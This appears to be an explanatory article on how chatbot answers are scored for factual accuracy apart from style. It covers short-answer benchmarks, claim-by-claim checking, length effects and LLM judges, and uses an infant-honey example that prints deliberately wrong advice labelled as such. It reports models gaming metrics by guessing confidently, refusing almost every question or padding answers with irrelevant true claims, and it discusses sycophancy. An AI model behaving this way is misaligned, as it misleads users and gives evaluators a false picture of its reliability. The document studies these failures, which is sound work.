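# Separating factual accuracy from style in evaluating chatbot responses, and what each reveals about social impact

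## What accuracy, style and social impact mean here

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on enormous amounts of writing and generate text piece by piece. Developers and researchers compare chatbots by scoring their answers, often with a single overall judgment. Either a user picks the better of two answers, usually without knowing which model wrote which (a preference vote), or a second language model picks (an LLM judge). The judgment depends on both whether an answer is true and how well it reads, and these can vary separately. Scoring accuracy and style apart helps researchers study which of them users or LLM judges rewarded, and which changes what users believe and do.

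Suppose a parent asks whether a six-month-old baby may eat honey. The correct answer is no. Honey can give a young infant botulism, a severe food poisoning, and the American public health agency's advice to parents, CDC's *Foods and Drinks to Avoid or Limit*, rules it out before 12 months, even stirred into water or smeared on a pacifier. Britain's NHS gives the same advice. Here are four invented answers, two right and two dangerously wrong:

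| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "No. Wait until 12 months. Honey can cause botulism, a severe food poisoning." | "What a lovely stage to have reached! Honey will have to wait until 12 months, though. It can cause botulism, which is a severe food poisoning." |
| **Wrong** | "Yes. Fine from 6 months. Honey cannot cause botulism, a severe food poisoning." | "What a lovely stage to have reached! Honey is fine from 6 months. It cannot cause botulism, which is a severe food poisoning." |

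If a voter prefers a correct, polished answer to a wrong, plain one, we can't tell from the vote whether they rewarded accuracy, polish or both. If they prefer a wrong, polished answer to a correct, plain one, polish evidently decided the vote, but we can't tell whether they missed the error or noticed it and liked the friendlier text anyway. Scores out of ten have the same problem, because a rater could give seven to both the correct, plain answer and the wrong, polished one, for opposite reasons. The problem arises in practice, since style does affect preference votes.

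### The terms

Factual accuracy is the degree to which the claims in an answer are true, where a claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. Each answer in the table makes three claims, about when honey becomes safe, whether it can cause botulism, and what botulism is. The wrong answers get only the third claim right, so advice that could put a baby in hospital still scores one out of three. An answer's accuracy can also change over time. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot to help with quiz questions, one of which asked which country has the most forest per head. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but it is now Guyana.

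Style is how an answer is presented (its length, formatting, tone, fluency and expressed certainty), to the extent that this can change while the claims stay the same. Substance is what the answer says, including its claims, its reasoning and whatever it endorses. Substance is broader than accuracy, because an answer can reason badly from true claims or endorse a plan that can't be marked true or false. Padding an answer changes only its style, but lengthening it with new facts changes its substance. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) counted citations, key facts and statistics as "information detail" and measured the confidence of the wording separately. Similarly, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has one heading for factual accuracy and other standards of competence, another for conversational style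 and a third for formatting.

Fluency is how grammatical and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. "Baby no honey before 12 month" is correct but not fluent. Warmth is how friendly and well-meaning the wording makes the writer seem. A text can be fluent but cold, like most instruction leaflets, or warm but full of spelling mistakes. Neither fluency nor warmth shows whether a text is accurate, although training a model to be warmer can lower its accuracy.

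Expressed certainty is how sure an answer sounds, as distinct from how likely it is to be right. Wu and colleagues looked for hedges such as "might", "possibly" and "could", and for confident wording such as "clearly", "proven" and "without a doubt". Readers also disagree about what a stated confidence refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence percentages displayed under an answer. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these interpretations within one interview.

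### Where the line is hard to draw

Hedging is the most common case in which style and accuracy are hard to separate. "Honey is dangerous for a six-month-old" and "honey might be dangerous for a six-month-old" differ in tone, but they also make different claims, since evidence could refute the first without refuting the second. Expressions of certainty can also add new claims. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues showed some participants advice on caring for a snake plant, introduced by a line saying that plant experts agreed on it. The line appeared above both the correct advice (water sparingly) and the incorrect advice (water every day), where it added a second false claim. The low-confidence wording could also mislead. When attached to a correct calculation from Newton's second law, it warned of possible disagreement "in the math world", which suggests a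 dispute that does not exist. An experimenter who means to change only how sure an answer sounds may therefore change its accuracy as well.

The honey example shows that leaving out a warning is a matter of substance, even though it can look like a stylistic preference for brevity. According to the California Department of Public Health's *When to Avoid Honey*, not every jar contains the bacterial spores, a single exposure is not usually considered risky, and honey does not cause most cases of infant botulism today. The University of Florida's agricultural extension service, UF/IFAS, adds that nobody has found the toxin itself in honey, and that the danger is spores colonising the infant's undeveloped gut. A chatbot could write an answer using only the reassuring statements. Every claim would be true, so a score that counts only the claims an answer makes would give it full marks, but a parent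 would come away thinking honey was fine. The answer would omit the warning not to give infants honey, which matters most because avoiding honey is the only known way to prevent the illness, according to the Infant Botulism Treatment and Prevention Program's *Avoiding Honey* (2025).

Agreement is even harder to classify as substance or style. Suppose the parent adds that her own mother fed honey to four babies without any trouble. The reply "your mother obviously knew what she was doing" sounds kind and contains little for a fact-checker to check, but it endorses giving honey to babies. "It's good that you asked first" is just as kind and endorses nothing false. The first reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating users when the facts or a fair judgement do not support them. Sycophancy belongs to substance, however pleasant the tone, because it concerns what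 an answer endorses.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to vary a chatbot's stance separately from its demeanor. Their chatbots discussed self-driving cars, either siding with the user or giving both sides throughout, and were either complimentary or neutral in demeanor. The separation was imperfect because the instructions for the complimentary demeanor recommended phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which express agreement. Those instructions also applied to the chatbot that was supposed to stay balanced, so it could agree with users before giving them both sides.

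### Why readers run the two together

Psychologists studied this confusion long before chatbots existed. The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on the judgement of particular traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. He acted warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Students liked him far more in the warm version (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most who saw that version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. When 34 other students watched the tapes without sound, their ratings hardly differed, so his appearance had not changed between takes. Most students denied that liking him had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed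 cause and effect, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

As in much chatbot research, the experiment didn't fully separate style from substance, because the instructor's warmth lay partly in what he said. In one tape he welcomed class discussion, and in the other he set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students also rated matters of taste, so concluding that a friendly chatbot's facts will seem sounder goes beyond what the experiment tested.

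Processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes something in, is more closely related to judgements of truth. It describes the reader's experience, whereas fluency alone describes the text. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were easier or harder to read on a white background. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly above that rate.

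This classic result now looks shaky. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. Its pooled analysis with earlier studies suggests that the colour effect is less robust than psychologists had thought. The effect of repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has much better support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repeated statements seem truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread). These studies tested colour and repetition rather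 than smooth prose, so applying them to chatbots is an extrapolation, though a natural one. Ease of processing can also be a reasonable guide to truth. As *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, and may deserve more credence because it is coherent.

### What counts as social impact

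Social impact means measured effects on what users believe, whom they trust, how they treat others and how much they depend on the chatbot. The effect on belief is the most direct. Wu and colleagues asked 304 people to mark their belief in a statement on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after they read an AI-generated response. The slider could not be set to 50%, so everyone had to take a side. Crossing 50% counted as a belief switch, and the distance moved towards or away from the AI's position was the belief shift. A parent who goes from 90% sure that honey is unsafe to 60% has shifted by 30 percentage points without switching, a change that a yes-or-no question would miss.

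Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues also measured underreliance, which means rejecting correct answers. Measuring both matters because a user who rejects every answer never overrelies. Each participant saw three correct and three incorrect answers and could look elsewhere, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. This record is better evidence of checking than people's own reports.

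Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do. More trust is an improvement only where it is warranted. Measured trust also depends heavily on when researchers ask. Warren and colleagues measured it before and after telling participants whether the chatbot was right. Correct answers led to only 0.08 standard deviations more trust than incorrect ones before participants were told, and 1.94 more afterward. The first figure is more relevant to everyday use, where nobody tells people whether the chatbot is right.

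The remaining outcomes take longer to appear. Conduct towards others covers, for instance, whether someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot then apologises or refuses to back down. Dependence covers relying on the chatbot for company or decisions, and finding it hard to give up. Questionnaires do not always separate these outcomes from trust. Sun and Wang's scale of "affective trust" includes an item on whether the user would feel a personal loss if the chatbot were no longer available, which seems to measure attachment at least as much as trust.

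### Varying accuracy and style independently

In ordinary use, accurate answers also tend to be well written. A stronger model may make fewer errors and also write better, so if users trust polished answers more, polish may not be the cause. The model's strength is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (polish) and the outcome (trust) and so distorts the apparent link between them. The standard remedy is a 2 × 2 crossed experiment, in which researchers prepare plain and polished versions of both accurate and inaccurate answers, then randomly assign readers to the four combinations.

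Take the four honey answers and imagine that researchers show each to a separate group of parents, then ask whether the answer was correct. Say 70% accept the right, plain answer and 80% the right, polished one, while 30% accept the wrong, plain answer and 60% the wrong, polished one. The main effect of a factor is its average effect across both levels of the other factor:

- Accuracy: (70 + 80)/2 − (30 + 60)/2 = 30 percentage points.
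- Style: (80 + 60)/2 − (70 + 30)/2 = 20 percentage points.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here polish adds 10 points to the right answer and 30 to the wrong one, a difference of 20. The main effect of style alone would show that polish makes answers more convincing, but not that it helps the wrong answer three times as much.

Warren and colleagues' experiment provides real figures for the case without an interaction. About 4,100 of their participants saw an answer with a signal of high or low confidence, which was a label or percentage on the screen in most conditions and a change in the wording in one. They rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. High-confidence answers also averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. There was no significant interaction, so the two effects roughly add up, and a wrong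 answer presented with high confidence should rate about the same as a right answer presented with low confidence. Both effects are small, but it is uncomfortable that being right raised ratings no more than appearing sure did, even though the wrong answers included a starting dose of blood-pressure medicine five times the correct one.

Sun and Wang found the reverse pattern, an interaction with no main effect of one factor, although their experiment crossed style with agreement and left accuracy out. On a seven-point scale of how authentic the chatbot seemed, agreeing with the user lowered the complimentary chatbot's rating from 4.03 to 3.55 and raised the neutral chatbot's from 3.71 to 4.09. Averaged over both chatbots, agreement appeared to have no effect. The study had 224 participants, and the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.033). Participants also rated the complimentary chatbot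 as barely more complimentary than the neutral one, 4.97 against 4.81.

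## Scoring factual accuracy claim by claim

Researchers score accuracy in two main ways. When a question has one short, known answer, they compare the chatbot's reply with that answer. When the reply is long, they split it into claims, look for evidence on each, and count how many the evidence supports. Language models now do most of the splitting and checking, because people are slower and more expensive. Both methods are meant to ignore style. This is fairly easy with short answers, but a long answer's length can change its score even when the share of true claims stays the same.

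### Short questions with one known answer

SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, set the pattern for testing short answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how its 4,326 questions were chosen. One person wrote a question and its answer, with a link to the evidence. Another answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in only if the two answers agreed. The writers had to ask "which city" rather than "where", so that only one answer would be correct, and discard any question that all four of the OpenAI models they tried got right. Because this removed easier questions, a chatbot that scores 40% on SimpleQA won't necessarily get 60% of everyday questions wrong.

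A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst without contradicting the reference answer is correct. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and so is one that names both men, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

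These rules remove most of the effect of style. A bare name and a friendly paragraph get the same grade, and hedging doesn't change whether an answer is marked right or wrong. Graders still have trouble with some longer replies, though. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade the same replies ten times, then read the ones on which its grades varied most. Some added information to a correct answer, some gave an approximate number, and some half-declined to answer. In their revised test, they instruct the grader to judge only the part of a reply that answers the question. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing guesses. Many numerical answers now have an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and a reply of 8,333,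 which the old grader marked wrong, now counts as correct.

Wei and colleagues also estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One had two correct answers because an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in two different years. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, questions with disputed answers and other unsuitable questions, leaving 1,000. Models that can search the web score almost perfectly on these, so the test measures what a model retained from training and is a poor measure of the accuracy of a chatbot that looks things up.

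The scoring method can still let style affect the results of a short-answer test. Researchers often use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, as a multiple-choice test in which the model writes nothing. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and treat the most probable one as its answer. *HalluLens* (2025) examined the errors of one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. One explanation it offers is that a false option can receive a higher probability because its tone resembles the model's own writing.

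### What "I don't know" is worth

With three grades, there is more than one way to calculate a score. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy when attempted leaves out the questions it declined. Wei and colleagues combine the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low. Here are three of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested in 2025, with all figures in percent:

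| Model | Attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy when attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

Claude Opus 4 declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. It ranked ninth on accuracy but second on accuracy when attempted, which counts only the questions it answered, so it can look ignorant or careful depending on the measure.

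Kalai and co-authors (2025) argue that reporting only accuracy, as most benchmarks do, is harmful. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who train their models to do well on these benchmarks are therefore training them to guess and to sound sure, much as exams without negative marking teach students to do.

The F-score can still reward guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, the formula simplifies to F = 2C/(N + A). One more attempt, with probability q of being right, adds 2q to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the expected score whenever q is greater than F/2. GPT-4o's F-score is about 35%, so any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right would raise it on average. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with spotting the weakness, suggest giving 1 point for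 a correct answer and 0 for a declined question, and subtracting p points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if q is greater than p/(1 + p), which is 50% when p = 1 and 90% when p = 9.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o ranks higher on accuracy and F-score, but with a penalty of p = 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude scores −7.2. The choice of p is a value judgment. Someone asking whether a baby can eat honey would want a much higher penalty than someone arguing about football.

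Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark around this idea, with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. They instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and they report two measures alongside accuracy:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

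The index sets p at 1. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy and the highest index score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

Scores have risen steeply since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of those it didn't get right, so it still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is next at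 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

That last result points to the opposite danger of rewarding models for not answering. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero at launch and finished fourth. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe a real case they found while trying to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more accurate. One method, KnowRL, gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering gives a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. In several of their training runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything. KnowRL's published model improved from 2.00 to 5.71 on SimpleQA, but it declined most of the questions, and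 the metric excluded those.

Penalties for wrong answers make sense only if a model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their accuracy. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. Consistency is thus a better guide to accuracy than how sure an answer sounds, but users normally don't see how consistent an answer is.

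### Splitting long answers into claims

A short answer is right or wrong, but a long one is usually a mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, worked out a way of scoring such mixtures, using biographies as their test case:

1. They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages.
2. A language model split each biography into short sentences containing one piece of information each, and freelancers corrected the list.
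3. Other freelancers marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant.
4. The score for a biography was the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. The chatbot's score was the average over the biographies it agreed to write.

Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71%, although copying from the right Wikipedia page would have scored 100%. Accuracy was lower for more obscure people, falling from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. It also fell towards the end of a biography, where errors build on earlier ones, a pattern that a test with one-line answers can't detect.

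Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false. SAFE (2024) extends the method beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone (for example, replacing "it" with "infant botulism"), drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with a search engine. Researchers use SAFE with LongFact, a collection of open-ended prompts, and according to *FactAlign* (2024), the procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt. VeriScore, a later variant, extracts only verifiable claims, because its developers found that SAFE's relevance check was also discarding good claims.

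All these programs test whether a source supports a claim, which is not quite the same as testing whether the claim is true. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a checker that labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts in an answer's favour, so a true claim too obscure for the sources to support is scored the same as a false one.

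*ElementCheck* (2026) cites earlier findings that how finely an answer is split into claims also affects the results of checking it. The plain but wrong honey answer in the first section scored one out of three (33%), because its only correct claim was that botulism is a severe food poisoning. If a program splits that claim into "botulism is a food poisoning" and "botulism is severe", the same answer scores two out of four (50%).

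### How length gets into the score

The share of supported claims, or precision, favours saying little. One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, FAITH, produced a model that answered requests for biographies with a single sentence, containing 0.6 claims on average. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared. Researchers who use SAFE therefore add a measure of recall, which credits an answer for the number of true claims it makes, up to a target K. With S supported and N unsupported claims:

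- Precision: P = S/(S + N)
- Recall: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose K is 20. Answer A makes five claims, all true. Answer B makes 40, of which 34 are true.

| | P | R | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Answer B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

B wins easily, even though it makes six false claims and A makes none. The accuracy score therefore depends partly on length, which people would normally regard as a matter of style. If K were 5, A would score 1.00 and win, so the choice of K decides which answer is more "factual". That choice is partly arbitrary. Amatya and colleagues based K on the median number of claims per response in a group of models, and when they changed the group, F1@K moved by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

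Like SimpleQA's F-score, the formula also has the weakness that it can reward doubtful claims. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(K + S + N), and adding a claim raises it on average if the claim's chance of being true is greater than half the current score. Answer A scores 0.40, so adding any claim with more than a 20% chance of being true would raise its score on average. A model trained on this score can therefore raise it by padding answers with doubtful claims until they contain K supported ones. Beyond that point, a new claim helps on average only if its chance of being true is greater than the share of existing claims that are supported.

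This is defensible when the prompt asks for as much detail as possible, as SAFE's prompts do, but it suits ordinary questions poorly. The plain, correct answer about honey makes three true claims and tells the parent everything they need to know, yet its F1@20 would be 0.26.

A model can also pad its answers with true claims that are irrelevant to the question. FactGRPO, another of the five training methods, rewards a model chiefly for supported claims, with only a small bonus for relevance. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant but true claims in 36% of its biographies, and the more there were, the higher the reward. Such claims were about as common in every other model that gave long answers, including the original model with no extra training. When the researchers gave no credit for these claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a broader set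 of questions. Under the same test conditions, none of the five methods clearly improved on the original model, apart from FAITH's very short answers and one small gain for FactGRPO. The researchers used a small model and less training than the original papers, so larger models might benefit more.

### How often automatic checkers agree with people

Human readers and a grader can agree almost completely on short answers that have an accepted reference. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two, though they had written the questions to be easy to grade. When Amatya and colleagues regraded replies to TruthfulQA with a different grading model, up to a third of the grades changed.

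Long answers leave more room for scoring errors, starting when the answer is split into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers. One claim misrepresented its source, 13 were accurate but made no sense out of context, and they noticed only three omissions. These results are reassuring about any single list, but when Amatya and colleagues ran their own extraction program twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists less than half the time.

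Human checkers don't always agree either. Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biographies to two freelancers each, who agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims but on 88% of PerplexityAI's. The researchers also report that their automatic version comes within 2% of the human score. That is the error in a chatbot's overall score, where individual mistakes can cancel out. A program that wrongly accepts ten claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others gets the total right while misjudging a fifth of the claims. The 2% figure also depends on choosing the best version of the program for each chatbot. The version that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI.

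Amatya and colleagues tested individual judgements more directly. Two of them labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78%, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. The higher figure doesn't show that VeriScore is better than a person, because the consensus presumably leaves out the hardest cases. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Precision scores from such a program are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and claims flagged to a user as unsupported would often be false alarms.

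The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches and found little effect. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims 0.82 (1 is a perfect correlation). But when Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against only the subject's own Wikipedia article, which leaves out much that is true, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the models' ranking changed. Precision scores based on different evidence sources are therefore not comparable.

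Automated scoring can be much less accurate outside benchmarks. *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) describes an attempt to predict how support staff at a Dutch software company would rate the truthfulness of its chatbot's answers. The program, built from only 79 rated answers, caught 55% of the wrong ones, and its scores correlated weakly with the staff's (0.30). At that rate, without another check, nearly half the wrong answers would have reached customers.

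### When the claims are true and the answer is bad

Counting claims works best when a reliable source settles each one. Min and colleagues chose biographies for that reason, and they warn against using their method where facts are debatable or sources conflict, as they often do in political conversations. Even in PerplexityAI's biographies, five of the 30 unsupported claims they examined were subjective, such as praise for an actor's "heroic" achievements. Reference answers can also go out of date. According to *HalluLens*, TruthfulQA's answer that recreational cannabis is illegal throughout Asia was wrong while Thailand had decriminalised it. TruthfulQA's official answer to what happens if you wake a sleepwalker is "nothing in particular", so a model that gives reasons not to wake one risks being marked wrong for a more useful reply.

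Omissions are harder to deal with. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It accurately states that she lost her place in the line of succession and that she was queen, but doesn't explain how she regained her place. An omission is more dangerous in the reassuring honey answer described earlier. F1@K detects it no better than precision does, because any true claim counts towards K, so the answer could reach K with facts about beekeeping.

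A better remedy is to list in advance what an answer has to contain. The FACTS suite, a set of tests from Google, does this for questions about images. For *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), people wrote down the relevant facts for each question and marked the essential ones. A response passes if a judging model finds that it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% against 60%) but avoided contradictions less often (59% against 65%), a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide. When the judging model reported a contradiction, human raters agreed only 63% of the time.

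The suite's other three tests cover recall from memory, web search and faithfulness to a supplied document. In the document test, a judge first rules out responses that don't properly address the request, as Google DeepMind (2024) explained when it launched an earlier version. This stops a model from scoring well with accurate but unhelpful answers. The overall score is the average of the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score when the suite launched in December 2025, at 68.8%, up from 62.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted a 55% drop in errors on the search test between the two models, but the document test score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%.

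Lists of essential facts don't determine how much each error should count. In one of the FACTS examples, a model described a mural by the artist Kay Rosen and covered all four essential facts, but gave the wrong colour for her signature. The response failed, just as it would have if the model had described a different painting. FActScore instead gives every claim equal weight, so telling a parent that honey is safe lowers the score no more than getting the colour of the jar wrong. Weighting errors by their likely harm would handle both cases better, but somebody would have to choose the weights, so people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the score.

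## Scoring style while ignoring accuracy

A style score should be the same whether an answer is true or false. The simplest measures, such as word counts, meet this requirement because they don't depend on the facts, but they miss most of what readers notice. An LLM judge comes closer to a reader's impression, but it also processes the answer's content, which may affect its score.

### Counts and readability formulas

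Software can count words, headings, bullet points and bold type exactly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave simple prediction programs only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. One program matched 67.4% of human votes in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, compared with the 50% that guessing would match.

Readability formulas combine such counts. Flesch Reading Ease uses the average length of sentences and words, and a higher score means an easier text:

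Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words/sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables/words)

The two plain honey answers in the first section, one right and one dangerously wrong, each have 13 words, three sentences and 21 syllables, so both score 65.8. The formula doesn't depend on accuracy, but it doesn't depend on word order either, so scrambling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the score.

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) applied measures of this kind to 1,320 simulated conversations on 11 health topics. The program VADER scored sentiment from −1 to 1, mainly by looking words up in a list of positive and negative terms.

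| Model | Average words | Flesch score | Sentiment, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 227 | 26.7 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 41.8 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 42.8 | −0.22 |

Half the questions mentioned a social media influencer, which made the answers about 17 words longer and lowered their readability scores by 3.7 points. American health authorities recommend a score of roughly 60 to 80 for patients. At least one answer met this standard, since the highest score was 70.21, although Scherr concludes that none did. Every answer had to recommend three websites, and web addresses may have lowered the scores if the program treated them as very long words.

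Scherr calls GPT-4o's answers warmer, but positive words don't necessarily make an answer friendly. The health topic explained 38% of the variation in sentiment, perhaps because words like "pain" count as negative even in a kind answer. The audit also used a small language model to score six kinds of bias, including length bias and religion bias. Within a topic, the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, so the scores barely distinguish one kind of bias from another. Scherr didn't score accuracy, so the audit can't show whether the longer answers were better informed.

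Word lists like Wu and colleagues' can also measure expressed certainty. But in "babies may have honey from 12 months", "may" gives permission, and a program that counts it as a hedge would record doubt. A model that reads the whole sentence can avoid this mistake. Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, uses a classifier to label tone.

### A judge told to rate only fluency

Developers can also tell an LLM judge to rate one quality and ignore the rest. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, where they removed part of the recognisable style that chatbots acquire in the later stages of training. To check whether the altered texts still read well, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare pairs of texts and rate the fluency of each from 1 to 5. A 5 reads naturally throughout, a 3 makes the reader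 slow down or reread in places, and a 1 is very hard to read. A text with a few minor slips should normally earn a 4.

Most of the instructions concern what the judge must ignore. Each exclusion prevents a particular distortion:

| The judge must ignore | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Factual errors | A smooth false sentence would score lower than a smooth true one. |
| Relevance to the prompt | Going off topic would cost marks twice, because another prompt scores relevance. |
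| Length, depth and detail | A better-informed text could win on substance. |
| Formality, polish and whether a person seems to have written it | Removing the AI-like style would look like a loss of fluency, even if the text read just as easily. |
| Technical vocabulary | Scientific abstracts, one of the five kinds of text in the study, would score lower than stories. |
| Tidy headings and lists | Formatting would count as fluency. Corrupted symbols still lower the score, because they disrupt reading. |
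| An abrupt ending | A text cut off at a length limit would lose marks for the missing part. |

The judge must declare a tie and give two texts the same score when they are about equally fluent, even if both are bad. If it had to pick a winner, it might choose based on accuracy or polish instead. The judge also compares each pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first.

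One author rated 60 pairs without knowing which system had produced which text, and favoured the same side as the judge in all three fluency comparisons. The judge's differences were larger. It scored ordinary chatbot text 1.69 points above text from models without the later training, while the author scored it 0.86 above. This is weak evidence, because there was only one rater, who had a stake in the result. It also doesn't test whether the judge followed the exclusions, since nobody changed a fact to see whether the fluency score moved. One exclusion is hard to follow even in principle, because the instructions count coherence as part of fluency. An answer that calls honey safe and then unsafe could therefore lose marks for a factual contradiction.

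Researchers sometimes score qualities separately and then combine the scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a judge rate each answer from 0 to 4 for fluency, following instructions and expressing a requested trait, then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 4, 4 and 1 gets the same combined score, 2, as one rated 2 on everything, so readers can't tell from that score whether fluency was the problem.

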